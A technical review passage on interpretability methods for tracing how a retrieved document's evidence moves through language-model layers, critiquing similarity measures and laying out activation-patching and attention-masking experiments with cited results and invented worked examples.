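In Yeh and Li's experiments, relevant documents changed many answers to hard questions while apparently moving the hidden state very little. Hard questions were defined as those the models got wrong without a document. With a relevant document, the models got 62% to 81% of them right on three of the question sets and 35% to 44% on StrategyQA. Yeh and Li take the small movement as a sign that relevant documents mostly confirm what the model knows and have limited effect on hard questions, but these accuracy figures don't fit the claim about hard questions.

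The plots may hide part of the movement. They come from *principal component analysis*, which keeps the directions along which the states vary most, and here those directions probably separate refusals from answers. For the question about who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival, the difference between "Jimi Hendrix" and another guitarist could lie along a direction that the plot leaves out. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that at layers where texts in different languages looked most alike, the language could still be read from the directions that principal component analysis discards.

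### Small differences late in the model

In Llama 4, the hidden states with a relevant document start far from the no-document states, approach them after layer 35 and are close to them at layer 46. Sun and colleagues found a similar late rise in similarity when they removed the evidence. A simple calculation shows that the same curve can arise without any loss of evidence, so the rise doesn't prove that the evidence has stopped mattering by then.

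Suppose the hidden state has two parts at right angles. One has length 1 and is present only with the evidence. The other has length $s$ and is the same on both prompts. The two states are then $(s, 1)$ and $(s, 0)$, and their similarity is

$$\cos = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+1}}$$

The similarity is 0.894 for $s=2$ and 0.995 for $s=10$, even though the evidence component is the same and the distance between the two states is 1 in both cases. When $s$ is large, one minus the similarity is about $1/(2s^2)$, so doubling the shared part cuts the measured difference to roughly a quarter. Such growth is realistic, since *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) found that the length of the residual stream increases roughly exponentially with depth.

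Even if the evidence component keeps the same length, its effect can change, because models rescale the hidden state to a standard length before each block and before the output matrix. After rescaling, the component's length is 0.447 of the vector's length when $s=2$ and 0.0995 when $s=10$. Its direct effect on the output scores therefore falls by a factor of about 4.5, unless later weights make up for it. They may partly do so, since *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that the learned weights applied after this rescaling grow with depth in 16 pretrained models. The cosine and the distance are therefore not enough to determine how much the evidence still matters.

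Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared late states with predictions directly. Their study concerns word senses, not retrieved documents. They put words such as "bank" into sentences that call for different senses and compared the word's hidden states at every layer. Depending on the model, they had 156 to 167 pairs of unrelated senses and 86 to 94 pairs in which a word had gained a newer sense, such as "mouse". They also used activation patching to swap the word's state between two sentences at one layer, and counted how many of the ten likeliest next tokens matched those of the sentence that supplied the state. For unrelated senses, the results were:

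| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Small | Cosine distance (mean) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| | Matching tokens after swap | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Cosine distance (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| | Matching tokens after swap | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Cosine distance (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
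| | Matching tokens after swap | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

In all three models, the hidden states differed most in the middle layers and moved partly back together in the late ones, while the next-token predictions read from them with the logit lens grew further apart and differed most at the end. The swaps show that the late states still determined the output, so the smaller distance between them does not mean that the distinction was lost. Their effect on the output was partly inevitable, because few layers remained that could change the prediction.

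The growing gap between predictions is less certain than it looks, because Scott and colleagues describe multiplying the hidden state by the output matrix without mentioning the rescaling that normally comes first. If they left it out, longer vectors alone would make the predictions differ more. For example, if two tokens have scores $(1, 0)$ in one sentence and $(0, 1)$ in the other, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predictions, the measure they used, is 0.46. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the divergence to about 10 without changing the directions of the score vectors. In Llama, some late values were infinite because the predictions had become almost certain. Such certainty would be unusual when predicting the word after "bank".

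Their word-order control deserves a closer look as well. To check that the distances in Llama reflected meaning and not just position, they compared them with distances for words whose sense stays the same, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The distances for ambiguous words were larger at every layer:

| Median cosine distance in Llama-3.2-3B | Early | Middle | Late |
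|---|---|---|---|
| Different senses | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Same sense, different word order | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |
| Difference between the two | 0.370 | 0.323 | 0.292 |

The control rises and falls too. The last row, a subtraction that Scott and colleagues don't make, has no peak in the middle layers. The subtraction is only a rough correction because cosine distances aren't additive. Still, it suggests that much of the rise and fall would occur with any change of context.

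Some of the study's sentence pairs, such as "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", differ only after the ambiguous word. A model that reads only earlier tokens must have the same hidden state at "pen" in both sentences. Such pairs should have failed the study's check that the predictions differ, unless that check used a later token.

A small difference between hidden states can still contain readable information. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports a comparison closer to evidence removal, in which 17 models answered 100 questions with and without a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text. Usama and Chang measured similarity with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares how a set of vectors is arranged in two conditions and equals 1 when the arrangements match. For safety instructions, CKA stayed above 0.95 at more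 than 90% of layers. Yet in the 14 models they probed, a linear classifier could use the difference between the two states to identify which of five kinds of prompt was present, with at least 85% accuracy at every layer, compared with 21% by chance.

The size of a difference can still be informative, however. Usama and Chang replaced the states at the five most-changed layers with those from the run without a system prompt, then did the same at the five least-changed layers. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the states at the most-changed layers had the larger effect on how much of the output was code. The test used only ten coding questions per model and patched five layers at once, so it is better evidence for ranking broad groups of layers than for ranking single layers.

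### Do late layers favour parametric knowledge?

Yeh and Li conclude from the late convergence that the last layers increasingly emphasise parametric knowledge, which agrees with the third stage in Sun and colleagues' account. They found the same convergence in base models, so instruction tuning isn't the cause. They also used linear probes to separate prompts with no document from prompts with a relevant one, and measured the states' average distance from the boundary. From a middle layer to the last, this distance fell by 0.17 to 0.32 in Gemma and Qwen, depending on the question set. The convergence was much weaker in Llama 4, where the distance fell by only 0.02 to 0.14.

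Even a strong convergence wouldn't show that memory caused it. On an easy question, the model gives the same answer with and without the document. The last layers prepare that answer's first token, so the two states should become more alike whether the answer came from memory or the document. In the study of ambiguous words, the states also reconverged, even though the sentence made the word's meaning clear in both conditions and no remembered answer competed with a document. And on hard questions, where a shift towards memory should do the most harm, the relevant document usually led to the correct answer.

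A fairer test needs three candidate answers. In the football example, the document supports "Real Madrid", the model's memory supports "Barcelona", and neither supports "Inter Milan". If the late layers favour memory, "Barcelona" should become more likely relative to both other clubs. If "Barcelona" and "Inter Milan" rise equally relative to "Real Madrid", the layers have only weakened the document's influence. Switching off what those layers add should then reverse this change.

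Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, included such a third answer. They studied the "dark" part of the hidden state, the 5% of directions that the output matrix hardly converts into word scores. They shuffled this part between the tokens of a prompt, except the first token, in four consecutive layers at a time. As a control, they shuffled another set of directions, chosen to do equal damage to ordinary text prediction. The table gives the share of questions on which Qwen3-8B preferred the target answer when they shuffled layers 20 to 23. The first two question sets require following a passage that contradicts known facts, and the others test recall with no passage.

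| Question set | Unchanged | Control shuffled | Dark part shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| ConflictQA (passage) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Cities (recall) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Sports (recall) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Celebrity (recall) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

So the model can lose most of its ability to follow a passage while its recall stays almost intact. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, which fell from 0.83 to 0.65 on NQ-Swap. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the recall questions are isolated yes/no questions, where shuffling between tokens may have less to disrupt than in a passage.

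When the shuffling made the passage's answer less likely, the remembered answer and the unrelated third answer became more likely by almost the same amount, so the model wasn't relying more on memory. A late fall in context use, even if real, would therefore not show that parametric knowledge has taken over.

The best evidence for the claim comes from *Who Asks, Who Answers*, where cutting off the last layers of Qwen3.5-9B hurt performance on knowledge questions far more than on retrieval. This is consistent with late layers having a special role in recall, but it doesn't show that they override a document. The role may also not be general, since *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers across tasks and model families and found that which layers matter depends on the task, the metric and the model.

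### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

A cosine similarity of 0.97 may not mean that two hidden states are closely related, because unrelated states can be just as similar. Hidden states tend to be *anisotropic*, meaning they cluster around a common direction. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* found that random pairs of states in the multilingual models it examined had an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers where languages looked most alike. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found values of 0.74, 0.84 and 0.94 in three code models, each at its least anisotropic layer.

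One way to allow for this is to rescale a similarity $c$ as $(c-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the similarity between unrelated prompts. If $b$ is 0.50, a similarity of 0.97 is 94% of the way from $b$ to 1. If $b$ is 0.95, the same similarity is 40% of the way. Because $b$ changes from layer to layer, a curve of raw similarity can rise or fall without any change in how much the evidence matters. The unrelated prompts should use the same template as the prompts being compared, since states at the colon after "Answer" will resemble one another more than states at random words do.

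Sometimes a few dimensions cause most of the anisotropy. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into the contribution of each dimension in four older models with 768 dimensions. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension supplied more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. Such dimensions can also determine which pairs look similar. When they removed three dimensions from the last layer of GPT-2, the new similarities explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones. They also set individual dimensions to zero and found that the dimensions that dominated the cosine weren't the ones that most affected the model's predictions.

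One remedy for a few very large dimensions is to standardise, subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Another is to compare the dimensions' rank order instead of their values, so that a huge value counts only by its rank. Switching to CKA doesn't necessarily help. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) used CKA to compare Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5 and got 0.81 to 0.82 for untrained versions but about 0.01 for trained ones, probably because of a few very large dimensions. A measure based on nearest neighbours rated the trained versions as more similar than the untrained ones, as expected.

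### Averaging over tokens

Some studies average the hidden states of all tokens before comparing prompts, which is a poor choice for evidence removal. Every token before the deleted span has the same state in both runs, so most of the states being averaged may be identical. The first token can also dominate the average. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the first token's vector reaches 310 times the usual length at layer 2. Cárdenas Piepereit got a similarity of about 1.000 for almost any two words until he left out the first token.

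Length matters even without such outliers. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, treat each token's state as a shared vector $\mu$ plus independent noise. For two unrelated texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected similarity of the averages is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\|\mu\|^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in each. Averaging shrinks the noise but leaves $\mu$ as it is, so longer texts look more alike. In their simulation, $d=4096$, $\sigma=1$ and $\|\mu\|=10$, which gives $\rho\approx 41$. Two texts of 1,000 tokens then have a similarity of 0.96, while a text of 1,000 tokens and one of 20 have 0.56, although their content is random in both cases.

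This effect appears in real models. Across four code models, the ratio of lengths alone explained 52% to 75% of the variance in how similar other programming languages looked to Python. The change in length from deleting two tokens in a long prompt would hardly affect the comparison, but the change from removing the whole document could. Comparing hidden states only at the final prompt token avoids the problem.

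### Differences inherited from earlier layers

Let $\delta_l$ be the difference between the hidden states with and without the evidence after layer $l$, and let $u_l$ be what layer $l$ adds to the residual stream. Then

$$\delta_l=\delta_{l-1}+\big(u_l(P)-u_l(\hat P)\big)$$

If attention brings "Real Madrid" to the colon at layer 17 and every later layer adds the same vector on both prompts, the bracketed term is zero from layer 18 on. The hidden states may therefore differ between the prompts across many layers even though only one of those layers brought in evidence.

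Accumulation also makes neighbouring layers look redundant. Suppose that each layer adds a vector of the same length at right angles to all earlier ones. The states after layers 20 and 21 then have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{20/21}\approx 0.976$, even though layer 21 added a completely new direction. Gahtan and colleagues summarise such similarities as *effective depth*, which equals the number of layers $L$ if the states of different layers are unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. When the layers add unrelated vectors, it is $2L/(L+1)$, which is less than 2 at any depth. Of the 16 models they measured, 15 fell below that value, mainly because real updates are correlated. They warn that a low effective depth does not prove that the layers do little.

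To find out what a layer contributes, one can compare $u_l$ on the two prompts instead of the hidden states. This removes the difference carried over from earlier layers, but not differences that arise because the layer's input has changed. For example, a feed-forward block at layer 25 will usually produce a slightly different output if its input differs, whether or not the change affects the answer.

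A layer may also cancel part of what the previous layer added. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) looks for pairs of adjacent layers whose contributions to the same token point in partly opposite directions. As a baseline, it uses adjacent layers' contributions to different tokens, which had an average cosine of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033. A cosine below −0.1 for the same token is therefore about three or more standard deviations below the baseline average.

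### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it corrects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract a per-layer mean | The direction that all prompts share | The result depends on which prompts supply the mean |
| Standardise each dimension | A few dimensions with very large values | Dimensions that contain only noise get equal weight |
| Length of the difference | Growth of the shared component | Ignores the rescaling before each block |
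| Compare what each layer adds | Differences that pass through from below | The layer's input has changed as well |
| Per-layer baseline | Changes that any edit, or any pair of prompts, produces | A shift to refusing remains unless the baseline prompts also cause one |
| Divergence of the output | Differences that don't affect the prediction | The final output doesn't locate the layer |

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, centre the vectors for each model and layer by subtracting the average vector of 5,000 words before they compute any cosine. In evidence removal, the result depends heavily on which prompts are averaged. Suppose the state is $(10, 1, 0)$ for "Real Madrid" and $(10, 0, 1)$ for "Inter Milan". Their raw cosine similarity is 0.990. Subtracting an average of $(10, 0, 0)$ from a large set of unrelated questions gives 0. Subtracting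 the average of just these two states gives −1, as it would for any two different states. One should therefore fix the set of prompts in advance and use many more than the pair under study.

Centring also makes small differences look large, so it helps to report the length of the difference too. Dividing that length by the average length for control removals at the same layer gives a ratio. A ratio of 1 means that deleting "Real Madrid" moves the state no further than deleting a control such as the referee's name does on average. Unlike the raw length, the ratio doesn't rise merely because all vectors get longer.

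Agreement across models is weaker confirmation than it seems. Many studies had found that the estimated number of dimensions the hidden states occupy rises in early layers and falls in later ones. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) proved that in almost all common networks the true number can't rise from one layer to the next, so this rise-and-fall pattern must come from the estimator. A similarity curve with the same three ranges in four models could likewise reflect a property that all four share, such as a growing residual stream.

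Output divergence is the only one of these remedies that measures an effect on the answer. Comparing the two final predictions, ideally only for "Real Madrid" and "Inter Milan", shows whether the evidence mattered. Applying the logit lens at each layer gives a curve of this difference across layers, but adds the lens's own errors. The lens would also mostly miss the directions that Kuleshova and colleagues shuffled, which have almost no direct effect on the word scores even though the model needs them to follow a passage.

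## Testing which layers the answer depends on

Changing a hidden state and letting the model finish its computation tests whether the answer depends on that state. Two forms of activation patching and one way of blocking attention do this layer by layer. Together they show by which layer the evidence has left the passage tokens and by which layer the answer has reached the final prompt token.

### Three interventions

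The model runs once on the match report with "Real Madrid" (the Madrid run) and once on its edited copy with "Inter Milan" (the Milan run). We assume both names have the same number of tokens. The output measure $m$ is the score of "Real" minus the score of "Inter" at the colon, before the model turns scores into probabilities. We use invented values of $m$, 4 in the Madrid run and −2 in the Milan run.

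*Evidence-position patching* tests how long the model still needs the tokens in the passage:

1. Run the Milan prompt and save the hidden states of "Inter" and "Milan" after every layer.
2. Run the Madrid prompt up to layer $l$, then overwrite the states of "Real" and "Madrid" with the ones saved after layer $l$.
3. Leave the other tokens alone, run the remaining layers and record the result, $m_l$.
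4. Repeat for every layer.

The result is easiest to read as a share of what editing the prompt itself does:

$$R_{\text{evidence}}(l)=\frac{m_{\text{Madrid}}-m_l}{m_{\text{Madrid}}-m_{\text{Milan}}}$$

If the patch lowers $m$ from 4 to 2.5, the share is 1.5/6, or 25%. As long as the share is well above zero, at least one layer above $l$ is still reading the name from the passage. Once the share is near zero, the later tokens already hold the information the model will use.

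*Final-token patching* goes the other way. It inserts the colon's state from the Madrid run into the Milan run after the same layer:

$$R_{\text{final}}(l)=\frac{m_l-m_{\text{Milan}}}{m_{\text{Madrid}}-m_{\text{Milan}}}$$

The first layer at which this share becomes large is where the colon's state is enough to determine the answer.

Both curves have fixed end points. Before layer 1, swapping the evidence tokens turns one prompt into the other, so $R_{\text{evidence}}$ is 100%. The final token is the same colon in both prompts, so swapping it changes nothing and $R_{\text{final}}$ is 0%. After the last layer, the values are reversed. One curve therefore has to fall and the other has to rise, as in the word swaps by Scott and colleagues, and the experiment only shows at which layers this happens. The end points are also a good test of the code, as is patching a run with its own states, which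 should change nothing.

*Layer-from masking* needs only the Madrid prompt. It blocks attention to "Real" and "Madrid" in a chosen layer and every layer above it, while lower layers attend to the passage as usual. "Inter" isn't in this prompt, so the log-probability of "Real" is a better measure than $m$. One can rescale it so that 0% is its value when the evidence is blocked in every layer and 100% is its value when nothing is blocked.

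### Reading an interval from the curves

All the percentages in this table are invented. They describe one question in a 32-layer model.

| Layer $l$ | Evidence tokens replaced after $l$ | Final token inserted after $l$ | Evidence masked above $l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99 | 0 | 2 |
| 11 | 92 | 1 | 9 |
| 12 | 41 | 2 | 55 |
| 13 | 18 | 3 | 78 |
| 14 | 6 | 4 | 93 |
| 16 | 4 | 9 | 95 |
| 17 | 3 | 62 | 96 |
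| 18 | 2 | 88 | 98 |
| 19 | 1 | 91 | 99 |

Replacing the evidence tokens after layer 11 produces 92% of the full effect, but replacing them after layer 12 produces only 41%, so layer 12 must have passed on much of the information. Both replacement and masking show that little is left to pass on after layer 14. When masking prevents the model from reading the evidence above that layer, the model keeps 93% of the log-probability. The colon's state starts to determine the answer at layer 17. "Real" overtakes "Inter" when $m$ passes zero, which requires a recovery of 2/6, or 33%.

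Suppose we decide in advance that the interval begins at the layer where the first curve drops below 90% and ends at the layer where the second exceeds 80%. The interval is then layers 12 to 18. Requiring the second curve to exceed 90% instead would extend the interval to layer 19, so the boundaries depend on the chosen thresholds.

After layer 15, the passage no longer affects the answer, but the colon doesn't have the answer yet. The information is probably elsewhere in the question, for example at "won". Patching all the question's tokens except the colon, after layer 15, would test this. Not every layer in the interval necessarily contributes, and layer 15 might do nothing for this question.

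One should find the interval for each question before averaging. If the answer appears abruptly at layer 15 for half the questions and at layer 20 for the rest, the averaged curve has two steps, though each question has only one. With more variation between questions, the curve would look like a gradual rise.

A real model can show almost no gap between departure and arrival. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B two-step sums with single digits and had it answer directly. Replacing the state at a digit's token after layer 22 of 28 changed the answer as predicted in 70% or 40% of pairs, depending on which digit differed. Making the same replacement after layer 23 changed it as predicted in only 2% or 1%. In pairs with different answers, inserting the other problem's state at the position just before the answer, also after layer 23, produced the other problem's answer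 in 76% to 95% of cases. So most of the transfer took place at layer 23.

The interval of layers depends on the kind of question as well as the model. When the same model had to name the capital of the country containing a given city, replacing the hidden state at the city's name as early as layers 4 to 12 changed the answer to another country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts.

### Evidence withdrawal in image classifiers

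The closest published match to evidence-position patching comes from image classification. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied pictures with a misleading cue, such as a water background behind a land bird. They ran each classifier on the picture and on a copy without the cue. At one layer at a time, they then replaced the states at the cue's location:

$$\tilde h_l=(1-M_l)\odot h_l^{+}+M_l\odot h_l^{-}$$

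Here $h_l^{+}$ and $h_l^{-}$ are the states with and without the cue, and $M_l$ is 1 at the cue's positions and 0 elsewhere. The paper's score has the same form as $R_{\text{evidence}}$ and uses the score of the originally predicted class as its measure.

Two of their choices are worth copying. They kept only pictures on which removing the cue lowered the class's score by at least a set amount, because otherwise the formula can divide by a number close to zero. They also kept scores below 0 and above 1 instead of cutting them off. In text, a share of 130% would mean that the patched run moved further than a complete edit of the prompt, which suggests that mixing the two runs produced a state that neither prompt would cause.

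Wang and Lu define *lock-in* as the first layer from which the score stays below a threshold for a set number of consecutive layers:

| Pictures | Classifier | Cases with stable lock-in (%) | Median depth, with middle half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8 | 0.61 (0.54–0.69) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1 | 0.57 (0.50–0.65) |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2 | 0.66 (0.57–0.75) |
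| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4 | 0.62 (0.54–0.71) |

They also measured what share of the difference between the two runs lay at the cue's own positions. In 80% to 89% of cases, this share fell before the patch lost its effect, so the difference had spread to other positions while the cue's positions still controlled the prediction. The same could happen in the football prompt, where the colon's state may already differ between the runs even though the model still needs to read "Madrid" again.

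The depths probably don't carry over to text. In these classifiers, neighbouring positions exchange information in both directions, so the cue can return from the surrounding positions to the ones the patch has cleared. In an ordinary language model, "Real" and "Madrid" receive no information from later tokens, which makes the text version of the test easier to interpret. A background also takes up a much larger share of a picture than two tokens do of a prompt.

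Wang and Lu found that lock-in predicted where correcting the states would help a classifier most, which is not part of how lock-in is defined. The best layer for correction came before lock-in in 83% to 91% of cases. On the group of pictures that the classifier handled worst, accuracy was 6.1 to 8.6 percentage points higher with the best correction before lock-in than with the best one after it.

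### Masking the context from a layer upward

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) introduced layer-from masking to find where a model recognises that its task is to translate. They gave four models five example translations between English and French, sometimes with an instruction, followed by a new sentence. Then they blocked attention to the examples from a given layer upward and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

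| Model | Layers | Where blocking the examples stops mattering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | About layer 25 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | Layers 15–20 |
| Llama 7B and its chat version | 32 | About layer 14 into English, 18 into French |

When the mask started in the lowest layers, the BLEU score was near zero, and moving the start up a layer made little difference. In the middle layers, each move up raised the score a lot, with jumps of more than 20 points. Above those layers, the score levelled off close to its unmasked value. Sia and colleagues conclude that by these upper layers the sentence's own tokens encode the task and the model no longer needs the examples.

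Another possible explanation is that the models stop reading any input at that depth. To test this, the researchers blocked attention to the whole input, including the sentence to be translated. The models needed that attention until much later layers, and GPT-Neo and Llama never returned to their unmasked scores. The plateau in scores is therefore specific to masking the examples. The equivalent test for the football prompt is to mask the whole document, and separately the referee's name, from the same layers used for masking "Real Madrid".

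A second experiment switched off all attention in a single layer. For Llama translating into French, performance dipped around layers 15 to 18, where the first experiment had also found the largest jumps. The agreement between two different interventions is good evidence that the translation depends on those layers. The results are weaker evidence about retrieved facts, because five examples all convey the same task, while a document may state the winner of a match only once. The models tested are also old and fairly small.

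Masking has a side effect that patching in another name avoids. If a head gives 90% of its attention to "Madrid", blocking that token and rescaling the rest multiplies every other weight by ten. The head then outputs a strong mixture of irrelevant tokens, which the layers above would rarely have received in training. With evidence-position patching, the same head attends to "Milan" and can copy a sensible replacement. If masking places the boundary several layers higher than patching does, this disturbance is one likely reason.

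### What reaches the final token before the answer

The final token's state may encode how to find the answer in the context before it encodes the answer itself. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie" and asked what one of the people loves. They copied the final token's state from a run on one list into a run on another list with a different arrangement. In Gemma-2-2B, states from layers 16 to 18 made the model retrieve an item from the second list. Depending on the case, it picked the item near the position of the first run's answer, the item belonging to the person in the first run's question, or the item that had been the first run's answer.

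The last of these could mean that the state already contained the answer. To rule this out, they changed the donor's answer to "cod", which wasn't in the receiving list. At the last layer before retrieval, the model didn't answer "cod", so the state held a pointer with no match in the list. One layer later, the model did answer "cod". They found the same switch in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, at a layer that differed between models but stayed the same across tasks.

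With the football prompts, final-token patching can detect the answer in the colon's state but not a pointer to it. The Madrid and Milan runs have the same question and sentence structure, so any pointer would be the same in both. With that pointer patched in, the Milan run would still produce "Inter Milan", and recovery would stay at zero until the layer where the state contains the name itself. Detecting the pointer requires a donor prompt with a different question, such as who refereed the final. Suppose the referee is Smith in the donor's report and Jones in the receiving one. If the patched model answers "Jones", the state carried the question or a pointer, and if it answers "Smith", the state carried the answer.

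Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, built this distinction into a sweep over every layer of twelve models. Their questions need two steps. In the donor prompt, the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office, and the model has to say where the ball is. The receiving prompt asks about a pen and puts Alice in the garden. The prompts are arranged so that each possible content of the inserted state leads to a different room:

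| What the inserted state carries | Room it should favour |
|---|---|
| The donor's finished answer | Office |
| The name Alice, used as a key for the next lookup | Garden |
| The position of the donor's fact in the list | Kitchen |
| None of these | Hall |

(The actual sweeps used letter codes or first names with numbers in place of objects and rooms.) For each room, Kale and colleagues measured how much the insertion changed its score and subtracted the change for "hall", because an insertion can raise the scores of all rooms together. They also rotated the rooms through the roles, so that the model's tendency to favor one room would not be mistaken for an effect of the insertion.

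In every model the key's effect was largest just before one particular layer. Across that layer it fell, and the finished answer's effect made its biggest jump. The table shows the span in which the middle 80% of the answer's rise took place, counting layers from 0:

| Model | Layers | Main rise | Relative depth | Largest jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16–24 | 52–77% | 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 18–20 | 58–65% | 19 |
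| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 22–24 | 81–89% | 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 28–34 | 68–83% | 28 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 52 | 29–40 | 57–78% | 40 |
| Granite-H | 40 | 25–35 | 64–90% | 35 |

Sun and colleagues found that hidden-state similarity in Mistral-7B fell over layers 15 to 29, while their attention measure peaked at layer 20. The tasks differ, but the comparison fits the idea that attention locates the transfer more narrowly than similarity does, because a difference between hidden states persists after the transfer ends.

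The last two models in the table are hybrids. Only four of their layers use ordinary attention, and most of the others that move information between tokens are recurrent layers, which keep a running memory of the text. In both models, the largest jump came at the last attention layer. To test that layer's role, Kale and colleagues made the state skip it by capturing the state before the layer and inserting it afterward. The key then had no effect in the hybrids, but it still worked in Qwen2.5-7B, which has more attention layers further up.

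Three further controls support the claim that the state carries a key. The first moved Alice to another place in the receiving prompt, and the favoured answer moved with her. In Nemotron-H, that answer ranked first among seven candidates in 86% of cases, against 14% by chance. The second separated the key from the position of its fact, and the answer mostly followed the key. The third replaced the donor with another that shared only the key, and the key's answer still gained by a factor of 3.4 over the other candidates. Donors that shared only the answer or only the position made the key's answer fall relative to the other candidates.

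A sweep over dozens of layers also needs a correction for the number of tests. If 40 layers have no effect and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, two layers will look significant on average. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which here would mean 0.125% per layer. With this correction, the hybrids that alternate attention and recurrent layers lost at most one layer, at the edge of their range of key-carrying layers. Single-layer ranges in the other models were no longer significant, so a claim that one layer stands out should be tested with the same correction.

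In some hybrids, the passage still affects the answer above the last attention layer, through the memory of the recurrent layers there. Kale and colleagues swapped the places stored for two people in those layers' memory. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of the newly stored place against the original answer by 2.7. The factors were smaller in three other hybrids, and three more showed no such effect. Someone who masked only attention in Nemotron-H would wrongly conclude that the passage can't affect the answer above layer 40.

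### Following the context is a separate choice

A layer can also control whether the model follows the document even if that layer brings in no evidence itself. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow an instruction either to use a statement such as "Paris is in England" or to ignore it. The trained Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 models did so with 85% to 95% accuracy. In each model, they found a single direction in a single layer that encodes the choice. Changing the model's internal state along this direction made it switch between the statement and its own memory, and the same direction worked in versions of the model without this training.

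The experiments used different pairs of prompts to locate different steps in the model's processing. To find where the model processes the instruction, both prompts have the same statement and question, and only the instruction changes. To find where it extracts the answer from the context, both prompts tell it to follow the context, and only the statements differ, as in the Madrid and Milan prompts. Someone who patches between "use the report" and "ignore the report" will find layers that affect whether the model uses the report, and could easily mistake them for the layers that carry the club's name.

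### How to measure the effect on the answer

The choice of output measure can decide whether a layer appears to matter. At layer 40 of Nemotron-H, inserting the state multiplied the odds of the key's answer against the reference by about three, but that answer ranked first in only about 40% of cases. Exchanging stored places in the recurrent memory changed the odds in nearly every case without changing the ranking, so a count of changed answers would have missed the effect.

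Counting changed answers shows whether an effect is large enough to matter to a user, but it makes the boundary depend on how confident the model was to begin with. If $m$ is 4 in the Madrid run and −2 in the Milan run, final-token patching needs a recovery of 33% to change the answer. If the values are 1 and −5, it needs 83%. With counting, the same rise could therefore appear to happen several layers later in the second case. The difference in scores is the better measure for locating layers, with the share of changed answers reported next to it.

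A single name's probability is the least useful measure, because it barely changes when the model gives one answer nearly all the probability, and it also falls when the patch merely disrupts the model's processing. The difference between two names' scores is mostly unaffected by such disruption, and a third club can again serve as a reference.

### Readable but unused, and what a null result means

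In Merin's question about capitals, the model needs the city's country but never writes it. At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier identified the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on. Yet replacing the whole state at that token did not change the answer at any layer tested up to layer 20, while the same kind of patch at the city's token did. Relying on the classifier at the last token would have led to the wrong position and probably the wrong layers.

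The failure at the last token is informative because the patch at the city's token succeeded. Without this *positive control*, a patch with no effect might only mean that the code changed the wrong position, the two prompts were too similar, or the patch was too weak. The fixed end points provide part of this control for whole states. For anything smaller, the control must be a case where the model certainly uses the information.

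Merin also replaced only the directions in the hidden state that encode the country, after removing those that encode the city's name. At the city's token, this changed the answer in 79% of pairs, nearly as often as replacing the whole state (85%). A similar patch in an arithmetic test changed the answer in only 1% to 3% of pairs, but removing the copied digits and the answer had left just 35% to 54% of the relevant directions. In small models trained for the purpose, this kind of patch worked reliably only when at least 55% remained. The low rates in the arithmetic test are therefore weak evidence about whether the model used the sub-answer.

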